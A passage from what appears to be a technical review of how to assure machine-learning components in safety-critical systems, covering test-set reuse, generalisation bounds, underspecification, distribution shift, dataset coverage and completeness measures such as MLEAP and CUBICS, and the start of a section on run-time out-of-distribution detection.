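The bound applies to a model that developers chose without looking at the test results. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, conclude that developers can use a test set only once, but few developers limit themselves to one use.

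How much the margin must grow depends on how the team reuses the test set. If a team fixes 1,000 candidate models in advance, tests them all on the same 10,000 items and reports the best, the margin has to allow for any of the 1,000 scoring well by luck. That replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ), and the margin grows only from 1.2 to 2.2 points. Usually, though, a team looks at one result before deciding what to try next. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) explains that the worst-case error then grows in proportion to √(k/n), for k tests on n items, instead of √((log k)/n). For 1,000 tests on 10,000 items, √(k/n) is about 0.32, which would leave almost no guarantee.

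Someone could reach the worst case by submitting sets of random guesses, noting which ones happened to score well, and combining them in a weighted vote. The combination would score well on that test set but no better than chance on new data.

Ordinary development seems to do much less damage. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, a standard image collection with 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, and their best attack inflated the score by about 3% after 5,000 tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than 100 competitions on the Kaggle platform and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly on one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking.

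This is reassuring for anyone ranking models, but assessors often work with much smaller error rates. An inflation of half a percentage point would be more than double the 0.2% limit on missed stop signs in the earlier example. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team hold the test data and tell developers only the results and the general character of any failures. Each report would still give the developers some information, so the team would need new flights periodically.

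### Bounds calculated from the training data

Generalisation bounds are upper limits on a model's true error, calculated from its training data. They have the form "true error ≤ training error + penalty", where the penalty depends on the number of examples, the confidence required and the model's capacity, meaning roughly how many different patterns it could have fitted. Labelled data are expensive, and such a bound would let developers use all of their data for training instead of keeping some for testing. It might also explain why a model generalises, which a test score cannot do. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) presents these bounds as one way to support the approval of learned components in aircraft.

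In the simplest version, the assessor applies Hoeffding's inequality to all N models that training could choose among. The penalty is then √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/2n) for n training examples. For a network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, trained on 50,000 images, ln N is about 37 million and the penalty is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous: it is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

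More refined measures of capacity have the same problem. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a type of model can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well a type of model can fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings.

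One network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training images whether the labels were true or random. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about the level of guessing, after training on the random ones. Techniques meant to discourage overfitting raised the test score with true labels to 89.05%, but the network generalised fairly well without them. Another network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet.

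A bound that depends only on the design of the network, the training method and the number of examples must give the same penalty whether the labels are real or random. With random labels the training error is zero and the true error is 90%, so the penalty must be at least 90 percentage points, even for the network that learned from real labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that networks can generalise, but that their architecture alone is usually too weak a basis for showing it.

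PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, get round this by charging for how much the model learned from the data. Before training, the developer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over possible models. Training produces a second distribution Q, for example the trained weights with a little random noise added. The penalty, in the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use in *Bound to Disagree*, is:

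√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, a divergence of 5,000 adds about 20 percentage points to the error bound, and a divergence of 50 adds about 2. A network that memorises random labels gets a large penalty because it has to move far from P. A related approach compresses the trained network, because a model that fits into few bits is one of relatively few possible models.

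These methods produced the first useful bounds for deep networks. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the earlier results, starting with a 2017 bound by Dziugaite and Roy for handwritten digits. By 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had brought the bound for digits close to the measured error. But both results apply to a randomised network, which adds fresh noise to its weights, whereas an engineer would normally install a network with fixed weights.

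In 2026 Bazinet and colleagues obtained useful error bounds for fixed networks on harder images. They trained a simpler substitute that has a good bound of its own, then counted how often it disagreed with the real network on unlabelled images. The real network's error can't exceed the substitute's error plus the rate of disagreement. An older kind of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave 3.8 × 10^21% for the same network. Another, based on dividing up the input space, gave 90.58%, slightly above the 90% error rate of random guessing.

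Göring and colleagues use the network's last internal layer, where images that the network treats as similar lie close together. They split the training data into five parts and train a network without one of them. The bound uses three measurements: how often the labels of a held-out image's nearest neighbours in that layer are wrong for that image, how often those labels differ from the network's prediction, and how often that prediction differs from that of a network trained on all the data.

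| Result | Images | Test error | Upper bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 (randomised network) | Digits | 2.5% | 17% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 (randomised network) | Digits | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 19.4% | 44.6% |

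An ordinary held-out test gives a tighter bound on the true error than any of the 2026 results. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the simple formula puts the true error of the last CIFAR-10 network in the table at no more than 5.5%, compared with the 2026 bound of 12.4%. The best result from Bazinet and colleagues is itself largely a held-out test, because they trained the substitute on a random part of the data and checked it on the rest.

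Generalisation bounds for language models are weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Lower is better on this scale, and pure guessing scores 15.62. The model's measured score was 7.37.

None of these results comes near a safety target. Xwing's limit for its runway detector is 0.01%, and 12.4% is 1,240 times that limit. Better theory would not close the gap, because the measured error of 4.3% is already 430 times the limit. Göring and colleagues name over-trust as the main risk of their work and say that their guarantee does not certify robustness or overall safety in deployment.

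### How a good average can hide a fatal group

Every bound so far limits an average over all inputs. Imagine a pedestrian detector tested on 10,000 images, 50 of which show wheelchair users at night:

| Group | Images | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users at night | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 9,950 | 50 | 0.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |

The held-out bound correctly puts the true error at no more than 2.1%, but the detector will probably miss a wheelchair user crossing the road at night. The overall error can fall while the detector gets worse at detecting wheelchair users. If the next version misses all 50 wheelchair users but only 25 of the others, its overall error drops to 0.75%.

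An assessor can apply the bound to each group separately, but each group then needs enough test items of its own. For wheelchair users at night, 50 images give a margin of 17 percentage points, and reducing it to 1.2 points would take 10,000 images.

Testers can also target a group of inputs only if someone has thought of it. A situation that makes up one in 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random test set of 10,000. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, describe deep learning as very sophisticated curve fitting, which works if the world is smooth in the same places as the fitted curve. In their experience, safety-critical systems often fail in cases that nobody anticipated and that differ sharply from the cases around them.

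### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Suppose every stop sign in a dataset is red and octagonal, and nothing else in the dataset is red or octagonal. The data then favours neither rule, and a model that has learned "red" gets the same score on held-out images as one that has learned "octagonal". But the two models give different outputs when the car passes a red shop sign or a stop sign that has faded to pink.

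D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They looked for underspecification in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained several copies of each system, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights.

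The copies did about equally well on held-out data. The researchers then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some compared results between groups of people or images, some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, and some changed one input in a way that shouldn't affect the output and checked whether it did. The copies' results on these tests differed noticeably in every application. If the only problem had been training data that was wrong for the task, copies trained in the same way should all have failed alike.

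The held-out bound is valid for every one of these copies, but the assessor cannot use it to determine which of them is safe to deploy. The differences between copies also add to the doubt about software updates, since retraining even on the same data with the same code may change the model's behaviour in ways that repeating the held-out test would miss.

Sometimes the wrong rule fits the training data best. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The most accurate model for the training distribution would use the ink, because it records a doctor's judgement. Using it would also raise the model's score on held-out images from the same clinics. But when the network is used in service to help make a diagnosis, the doctor may not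 have marked the lesion yet.

### When the inputs change

Grote and colleagues point out that learning theory offers no guarantee that a model will generalise once the distribution changes. Distributions change for many reasons. The virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, for example, and some of its early symptoms stopped being useful for prediction. A deployed model can also cause the change. If a robotaxi always brakes for cars that cut in, human drivers may learn to cut in more often.

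In the FAA study, the runway network trained on morning images did well on new morning images, but that result did not show how badly it would do at night.

A bound calculated after a distribution shift is easy to misread. Göring and colleagues report that their method "extends to distribution shift", because it gives useful bounds on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images collected to resemble ImageNet. For their best model, the error rises from 20.9% on ImageNet to 37.5% on the new set, and the bound rises from 23.1% to 43.0%. But they calculated the second bound from labelled images in the new set, so an assessor with only the original images could not have produced it. They also rebuilt the classifier from the new images, of which they had fewer, so the rise in error does not measure the effect of the shift alone.

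### What adversarial examples show

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed to mislead a model, often too slightly for a person to notice. Jha and colleagues list several kinds, including masks that cause errors when laid over any image given to a particular classifier, and small stickers that make a classifier misread a real traffic sign. Ten methods for detecting such inputs proved easy to bypass.

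Jha and colleagues take adversarial examples as evidence that correct classifications are fragile, since a network may misclassify several images that differ by a few pixels from one it gets right. They conclude that "it is reckless to assume this performance is robust", and they think the many people who treat adversarial examples as a security problem miss the point.

An error bound from held-out data can be valid even if small changes to an image can make the network fail. The images that cause these failures can be so rare among natural images that a random sample almost never includes one. How much they matter for safety depends on whether anything in service pushes inputs towards them. An attacker would, and dirt on a lens or a failing sensor might, though random disturbances produce errors much less efficiently than a deliberate search. Durand and colleagues think an attack on the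 images at an airport is unlikely, but they still want developers to check small variations because these also occur in normal operation.

The diagnosis of fragility is also disputed. According to Grote and colleagues, the predominant view is that networks pick up features that really help with prediction but that people can't see. On that view, the network has learned something true about its data, though it is something an engineer did not intend and cannot inspect.

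### Evidence in favour of trust

Learned models often keep working on new data. Feldman and colleagues note that when researchers collected fresh test sets from the same sources, by the same procedure, the best models transferred "rather gracefully". Models that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too. An assessor therefore has reason to treat accuracy inside the training distribution as some evidence of accuracy just outside it.

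Broader training helps as well. Göring and colleagues compared two copies of one network design on CIFAR-10, using the nearest-neighbour method to read off their answers. The copy with random weights was wrong 63.3% of the time, while the copy trained only on images from outside CIFAR-10 was wrong 18.0% of the time. A newer and much larger model was wrong 0.9% of the time.

Researchers also understand a little more about what separates learning from memorising. Göring and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that forced them to place images of the same class far apart internally. The networks still classified nearly 100% of their training images correctly, but their test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. An assessor may eventually be able to check whether a network groups images of the same class together internally, which would be more informative than a test score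 alone.

These regularities describe how models usually behave, but an assessor has to judge one particular model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports a method that deliberately trains models with similar accuracy inside the training distribution and different behaviour outside it. It concludes that similar accuracy inside the distribution does not guarantee similar behaviour outside it, and that a model may do well on unfamiliar data by accident and still fail unexpectedly later. The regularities are a good reason to prefer one candidate model to another, or to expect broader data to help, but they are a poor basis for a numerical claim in a safety case.

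### What a safety argument may claim

For a component like Xwing's, a defensible claim might be that, with this set of weights and on approaches drawn from the stated operational profile, the probability of missing the runway is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The calculation is simple, but the assessor also needs evidence that the test approaches were independent, matched the operational profile, were labelled correctly, and had not been used to choose the model. Each dangerous group of cases needs its own claim and its own data.

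The claim holds only while the aircraft stays within the stated conditions, so something has to keep it there or detect when it leaves. Europe's aviation regulator asks developers for generalisation bounds, but a bound can't show that either will happen. It also can't show that the component has no faults, because it only limits how often faults cause errors.

Developers can strengthen a claim by narrowing it. In one example, Durand and colleagues stopped a simulated search for failures early and estimated a failure probability of 0.58% per approach, 58 times the target. One of the remedies they suggest is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it worked well enough. This is sensible engineering, but a team that sets the boundary after seeing where the failures occur has used its test results to choose the claim, and should confirm the narrower claim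 with new data.

D'Amour and colleagues want developers to test explicitly for any required behaviour that the held-out test does not cover. For example, the runway detector might have to give the same answer when the lens is smudged or the runway has fresh markings. Passing such tests rules out particular bad rules that the network could have learned, but not those that nobody thought to test for.

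For a modest target, collecting the statistical evidence is feasible. By the 3/n rule, Xwing would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a missed runway to support its figure of 1 in 10,000. Its cargo airline flies more than 400 flights a week, so cameras on those aircraft could record that many landings in about a year and a half. Engineers could then test any finished version of the network on the recordings, but the guarantee would be strongest for the first version tested.

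## How can one tell whether the training data cover the situations that matter?

The 30,000 landings that Xwing could record would all be at airports the airline serves, in the weather it meets there. The second assumption of "trust but verify" is that the training data leave out no relevant scenario, and Rushby did not know how to check it. Researchers have proposed many measures of coverage, the share of relevant situations that a dataset contains. These measures can find gaps, but they all depend on how someone has divided the world into situations.

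### Completeness and representativeness

MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) by the French testing laboratory LNE, the software company Numalis and an Airbus subsidiary. It adopts EASA's definitions of complete and representative datasets. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work. It is representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are when the system is in use.

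A dataset can have either property without the other. Suppose that a pedestrian detector will meet four conditions, and that two teams each collect 10,000 images:

| Condition | Share of use | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| Dusk | 8% | 2,500 | 800 |
| Clear night | 1.99% | 2,500 | 200 |
| Foggy night | 0.01% | 2,500 | 0 |

Team A's dataset is complete but so unrepresentative that an average error measured on it would give foggy nights 2,500 times their proper weight. Team B's dataset is almost perfectly representative but contains no foggy nights. A random sample of this size can easily miss such a rare condition, so the omission doesn't show that Team B was careless.

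Real datasets have the same problems. The MLEAP Consortium examined recordings of air traffic radio in which women speak 25% of the samples. The International Civil Aviation Organization puts women at 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians. Among pilots, the dataset has 5.6% women, close to the roughly 5% worldwide, but among controllers it has 49.5%, against about 20%. The dataset is complete in that it includes both sexes, but how representative it is depends on the role. A collection of French voices for forensic research contained no teenagers, and every speaker belonged to the census category of executives and higher intellectual professions, which covers about a fifth of the population.

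### Counting against a description

Vidot and colleagues argue that, because images stand in for the missing specification, engineers have to describe the operational design domain thoroughly enough and show that the images represent it. Durand and colleagues want the description to list all the conditions, such as location, weather, time of day and type of runway, with their expected proportions. An assessor can then check whether the list is complete and the proportions are representative.

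The simplest check is to compare the range of each variable in the data with its range in the stated domain. The MLEAP Consortium studied the data for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The stated domain includes distances to the other aircraft of up to 60,760 feet, but the data include distances of up to 185,318 feet. The data also include drone speeds of 50 feet per second, although the stated minimum is 100. A mismatch like this means that either the description or the dataset needs correcting, even though data from outside the domain may do no harm.

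Counting also requires a record of the conditions for each example. Durand and colleagues therefore recommend storing the time, place and aircraft attitude with every image. The MLEAP Consortium could not look for missing combinations of conditions in a set of aircraft damage photographs, because the photographs came with too little information about them.

### Every pair present, one triple missing

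Some conditions are dangerous only in combination. Suppose engineers describe each street scene by six factors: lighting, weather, type of road, type of road user, distance and direction of movement. If each factor has four values, there are 4^6 = 4,096 combinations of all six, and most teams could not collect enough images of each.

Combinatorial coverage counts smaller groups of values instead. There are 15 ways to choose two factors out of six, and each choice allows 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 240 pairs. There are 20 ways to choose three factors, with 64 triples each, which makes 1,280. The t-way coverage of a dataset D is:

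coverage = (groups of t values that appear in D) / (groups of t values that are possible)

Continuous factors such as distance must be divided into bands before the method can be applied. The method comes from software testing, where interactions among a limited number of components have been found to cause nearly all failures (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*). Nobody has established the same for neural networks.

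If somebody deletes every image of a wheelchair user on an unlit road in rain from a dataset with all 4,096 combinations, 4,032 combinations remain. The deletion removes 64 because the other three factors can take any values. All 240 pairs remain, because wheelchair users still appear in rain under street lights and on unlit roads in dry weather, and other people still appear on unlit roads in rain. Pair coverage is therefore 100% and triple coverage is 1,279 out of 1,280, or 99.9%, even though the dataset has no images of the situation in which the detector may be most likely to kill someone.

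A data set can also get a perfect score when it is far too small to train a trustworthy pedestrian detector. Each image contains 20 triples, one for each choice of three factors, and 64 well-chosen images are enough to include all 1,280 triples exactly once.

Developers can also compare two datasets with each other instead of comparing one with all possible value combinations. Set-difference coverage is the share of value combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If the first dataset comes from operation and the second from training, it measures the share of operational combinations that are new to the model. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) applies the measure to labelled and unlabelled data, where it can help developers choose which examples to label next.

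### Coverage in a learned representation

Cody and colleagues tested whether set-difference coverage relates to accuracy. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and then showed it digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by three simple factors: which digit it was, whether the digit had a closed loop, and how dense the writing was. These factors hardly change when an image is rotated, and coverage calculated from them did not correlate with error.

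The researchers then added a fourth factor from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Images that the autoencoder treats as similar get similar numbers. The team reduced these numbers to two, plotted every image as a point in a square, and divided the square into 25 regions. An image's region became its fourth factor. With it, they obtained these results for pairs of values:

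| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated-image pairs absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues emphasise the third column, which rises steadily as accuracy falls. A safety assessor would care more about the fourth, which measures how much of the network's input in use was absent from its training data. That share is 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees, although the network is nearly always right at 15 degrees and nearly always wrong at 75.

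The measure was more useful for sorting individual images. On digits rotated 45 degrees, the network got 18% right among images with at least one new pair and 49% among images with none. Developers could use the measure to find hard test cases. But 49% is very poor for images that count as covered, given that the same network gets 99% of upright digits right.

Measuring coverage in a learned representation assumes that the compression keeps the differences that matter for safety. Here it reduced 784 pixels to two numbers. Training an autoencoder does little to preserve small details that contribute little to the rebuilt image, such as a distant pedestrian. Developers can choose a representation that suits the task better. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) reports a benefit from metric learning, which typically trains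 a network to place examples of the same class close together. The resulting representation still favours labelled distinctions.

### The distribution discriminator

EASA worked with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing autonomous flight, on a report about assurance for neural networks. According to Durand and colleagues, the report presents a distribution discriminator as a way to evaluate how complete datasets are. Such a discriminator is a function that decides whether data come from a given distribution.

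As a simple check, engineers can mix the dataset with an equal number of fresh examples from real operation and train a classifier to tell which source each example came from. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on held-out examples, the two sources differ, and the examples it classifies most confidently may show how. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference.

This test assumes that the engineers have a trustworthy sample of real operation and that the classifier can detect any difference that matters. Both assumptions are harder to meet for rare situations. Suppose that the dataset lacks foggy nights, which make up one in 10,000 real scenes, and otherwise matches reality. Even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.005% of the time, and distinguishing that from chance by its score alone would take about 270 million examples. The test also responds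 to differences in frequency, so it would reject Team A's dataset even though that dataset is complete. It therefore checks representativeness, although it was proposed as a check of completeness.

Durand and colleagues would combine the discriminator with S², a coverage indicator from the FAA. They acknowledge that S² so far applies only to a single artificial neuron without an activation function, which is much simpler than any network that finds runways.

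### Estimating what has not been seen

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a related problem during wartime codebreaking, and Good published the solution in 1953. Suppose that somebody has made n observations and sorted them into types, and that N₁ of those types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen type is:

N₁ / n

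This works because an observation's type is missing from the rest of the collection only if that type occurred once, which is true of N₁ of the n observations. If all the observations, including the next one, come independently from the same distribution, the next one should be of a new type with a probability of about N₁/n.

Suppose Xwing sorts its 30,000 recorded approaches by runway, weather, light and surface condition, and finds 90 types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next approach is of an unseen type is 90/30,000, or 0.3%. At 400 flights a week, that is about one such approach a week. The estimate is 30 times Xwing's limit of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, so the airline could not meet the limit if the detector failed on every unseen type. The detector may well handle most of them, but the recordings contain no direct evidence that it does. For unseen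 types to make up less than one in 10,000 approaches, no more than about three types should have occurred only once.

Good–Turing estimates how much is missing without anyone having to list it. But the sample must come from the operational profile. Team A's dataset would give a meaningless estimate because the team chose how many examples of each condition to include. The observations should also be independent, but approaches flown on the same afternoon are not, so new types may appear in clusters.

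The estimate doesn't account for factors that nobody recorded. If the log doesn't record fresh runway markings, Xwing will file the first approach to a repainted runway under a familiar type. The estimate also depends on the list of factors. It rises to 100% if the airline records enough factors to make every approach unique, and falls to zero if it records none, because all approaches are then of one type.

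### Neuron coverage and surprise

Some researchers look for gaps inside the trained network instead of describing the inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of artificial neurons that a set of inputs activates above some threshold. Goodloe found it easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Proponents of the measure hope it will reveal faults hidden in untested neurons, as code coverage can for untested lines of code.

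The experiments give little support to that hope. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural images and a more uneven spread of predicted classes. Cody and colleagues report that Li and colleagues had earlier found no correlation between coverage inside a network and its error on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues say that their own results on digits refute this, but those results concern coverage of factors derived from the images, so they don't answer the criticism of neuron coverage.

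The MLEAP Consortium tried neuron coverage on a network that finds lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The measured coverage depended heavily on the activation threshold. At 0.1, almost all the units in the middle of the network were active, and at 0.55, most of the first half was inactive. The consortium concluded that the network had learned a robust representation, which hinted that the data were fairly representative. But the dataset had only 28 images for training, six for validation and three for testing, and three test images are too few to support a conclusion about representativeness.

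Surprise measures use a network's internal activity to compare a new input with the training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2019) proposed two versions. One estimates how likely the input's pattern of activity is, given the patterns from training. The other divides the input's distance from the nearest training example of its predicted class by that example's distance from the nearest training example of another class. A set of test inputs has high surprise coverage if it spans the range from familiar to very surprising.

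Kim and colleagues found that networks were less accurate on more surprising inputs, and that retraining on inputs chosen for their range of surprise helped against adversarial examples. Surprise is therefore better supported than neuron coverage as a sign of likely error, and engineers can also measure it for single inputs at run time. Its weakness is that it depends on how the network represents similarity. If a network has learned to recognise stop signs by their redness, a red shop sign may not register as surprising at all.

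### What EASA's project found

MLEAP, short for Machine Learning Application Approval, looked for practical ways to show that a dataset meets EASA's two definitions. The consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and tools, tried the promising ones on small datasets, and then applied those that still seemed suitable to aviation data:

| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for under-represented combinations | Air traffic speech | Too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents |
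| Plot of images reduced to two numbers | Aircraft damage | Lightning damage thinly and unevenly covered |
| Entropy, a measure of information content | Aircraft damage | Useful only as a coarse check |
| Distances between classes inside the network | Aircraft damage | Inconclusive |
| Comparison with population figures | Speech, collision avoidance | Feasible, but dependent on expert judgement |

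The search for under-represented combinations was one of the more useful methods, because developers could use it to decide which recordings to collect, or at least which speakers to test separately. The plot was harder to interpret, because the consortium could not tell whether the scattered lightning images came from a narrow range that the data represented badly or a wide range that the data barely covered. The damage images also varied in size, so the team had to pad them with blank pixels, which made up about three quarters of the typical input.

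The MLEAP consortium found no method that could establish in absolute terms whether a dataset is complete or representative, and it calls this "an open challenge". Comparing two datasets is easier, but it does not show whether either is good enough. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in the executive summary of *MLEAP*, describe the information from all the methods as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis. The consortium recommends combining several methods, some before training and some after. It suggests that a reasonable first demand on developers is to document how they ensured completeness and representativeness, and why they chose that approach.

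That is a modest result for a two-year project meant to find acceptable methods. It also means that developers today rely largely on argument to satisfy EASA's definitions.

### How much evidence each situation has

A coverage score usually counts a situation as present whether the dataset contains one example of it or 10,000. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate account for each situation. They divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions such as weather and time of day, and count the component's successes r and failures s in each. With a neutral starting assumption, their formulas reduce to:

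expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. For people, the results included:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
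| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall success rate hides the poor performance in fog and how little evidence there is for that result. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs, the expected success rate was the same but the uncertainty was 21 times as large. An engineer could respond by collecting more images in fog or by excluding fog from the operational design domain.

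The detector's expected success rate on foggy dawns is 25%, which is hardly adequate, yet Herd and colleagues treat these conditions mainly as a gap in the evidence, where performance looks adequate but needs more testing. If the detector found 65% of people in fog, the probability of it finding five or fewer out of 22 would be below 1 in 10,000, provided the 22 cases were independent. Several of them may come from the same image, so the true probability is higher.

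CUBICS is most helpful when there is almost no evidence. The test data contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. An ordinary calculation gives a success rate of 0%. CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, so an assessor can see that the true rate is unknown.

CUBICS counts test results, so it measures the evidence about a trained component rather than measuring the training data directly. It also needs a manageable number of situations. Ten factors with four values each would produce more than a million situations, most of them empty, so the starting assumption would determine most of the results. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging the situations in a hierarchy but have not yet tried it.

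### Label errors, synthetic data and rare events

All of these counts assume that the labels are right. Vidot and colleagues name mislabelled data as one possible cause of unintended behaviour in a trained model. Wrong labels also distort the evidence about coverage, because an image counted under a situation it does not show can hide a gap in the data.

Misfiling a small share of results can greatly distort the estimates for rare situations. Suppose someone mistakenly files 1% of the clear daytime results in the table under foggy dawns. That adds about 28 successes and 15 failures to the original 22 cases. The expected success rate in fog rises from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the situation looks safer and better tested than it is. Herd and colleagues consider their method robust to moderate errors of this kind, but found that even a few errors visibly affected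 the estimates for situations with little data.

Software can help to find wrong labels, usually by looking for examples where a model confidently predicts a different label. The MLEAP Consortium ran one such tool, Cleanlab, on its aircraft damage photographs. Cleanlab flagged three labels, all of which were correct on inspection. The test was not fair, because the consortium had to check the same images it had used for training. The tool was more useful for finding near-duplicates, which increase the number of examples without adding much evidence. They made up 143 of the 3,659 training images of dents.

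It can also be unclear how much synthetic data add to a dataset. The MLEAP Consortium made 20 altered copies of each example of lightning damage, which largely filled the gaps in its plot. The consortium took this as a sign that the dataset was much more complete. But every copy came from one of the same few photographs, and the entropy analysis suggested that the copies redistributed existing information without making the images richer. For dents, the altered copies changed the pattern of the original data, which may have made the dataset less representative.

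A simulator can produce conditions that the photographs lack, such as snow on a runway. But its images are only as realistic as its model of snow, and a network may learn from details that exist only in the simulation. Durand and colleagues therefore want developers to validate any simulator through flight tests. Such validation is hardest for the conditions where simulation is most useful, because engineers have few real images of them.

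Random sampling can't be relied on to capture rare events. By the 3/n rule, a team would need about 300,000 random scenes to be 95% sure of including at least one instance of a one-in-100,000 event. Durand and colleagues recommend adding rare cases to the test set deliberately and weighting them by their likelihood in operation. With those weights, Team A's dataset can be used to estimate an average error. If the detector misses 20% of people on foggy nights, and foggy nights have a weight of 0.01%, they add 0.002 percentage points (20% × 0.01%) to the overall error. An assessor would hardly notice so small a contribution, so foggy nights still need a separate limit.

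### Coverage of what?

A sceptic can object that coverage is always relative to a chosen list of factors, so a score of 100% may only mean that the list was short. The digit experiment supports this objection, because the researchers' first three factors did not capture the rotation they had applied to the images.

The choice of categories matters as much as the choice of factors. The MLEAP Consortium divided the distances in the collision-avoidance data into four bands. It found 94.9% of the examples in the band beyond 2,000 feet, which it had called safe, and none between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. It concluded that the bands were wrong and the data were probably fine. But it declined to redraw the bands to suit the data, because experts should set them beforehand from knowledge of the task. Developers who could fit the bands to the data could obtain whatever score they liked.

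Conventional assurance has the same limitation, because hazard analysis also depends on somebody thinking of the hazard. A list of factors, like a written requirement, at least lets outsiders look for gaps. For example, a pilot who reads Xwing's list can ask why it does not mention fresh runway markings.

Engineers can also test the list against failures. If it includes everything important, failures within one situation should be roughly random. Suppose that a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians on clear nights, in recordings from 20 nights with 50 pedestrians each. Chance would produce about one miss per night. If 15 of the misses come from a single night, the list omits something important about that night. Herd and colleagues mention dark clothing as a factor that could cause such a cluster. The engineers can then add the missing factor and count again.

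This kind of check can find a missing factor only if the factor varies within the data. If no recording includes a wheelchair user, the check will show no cluster of failures, and the engineers will have to learn about the gap from an expert, another operator's records or an accident.

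## Can a system recognise inputs unlike its training data while it runs?

However carefully engineers look for gaps in their data, some situations will still be missing. Catching them is the run-time half of "trust but verify", and it has four steps:

1. Before deployment, engineers build a compact description of the training inputs.
2. They define a score that measures how far a new input lies from that description.
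3. They set a threshold, usually one that only a small share of familiar inputs, such as 5%, would exceed.
4. In service, the system scores every input. Above the threshold it falls back to something safer, such as slowing down, abandoning a landing or calling a human operator.

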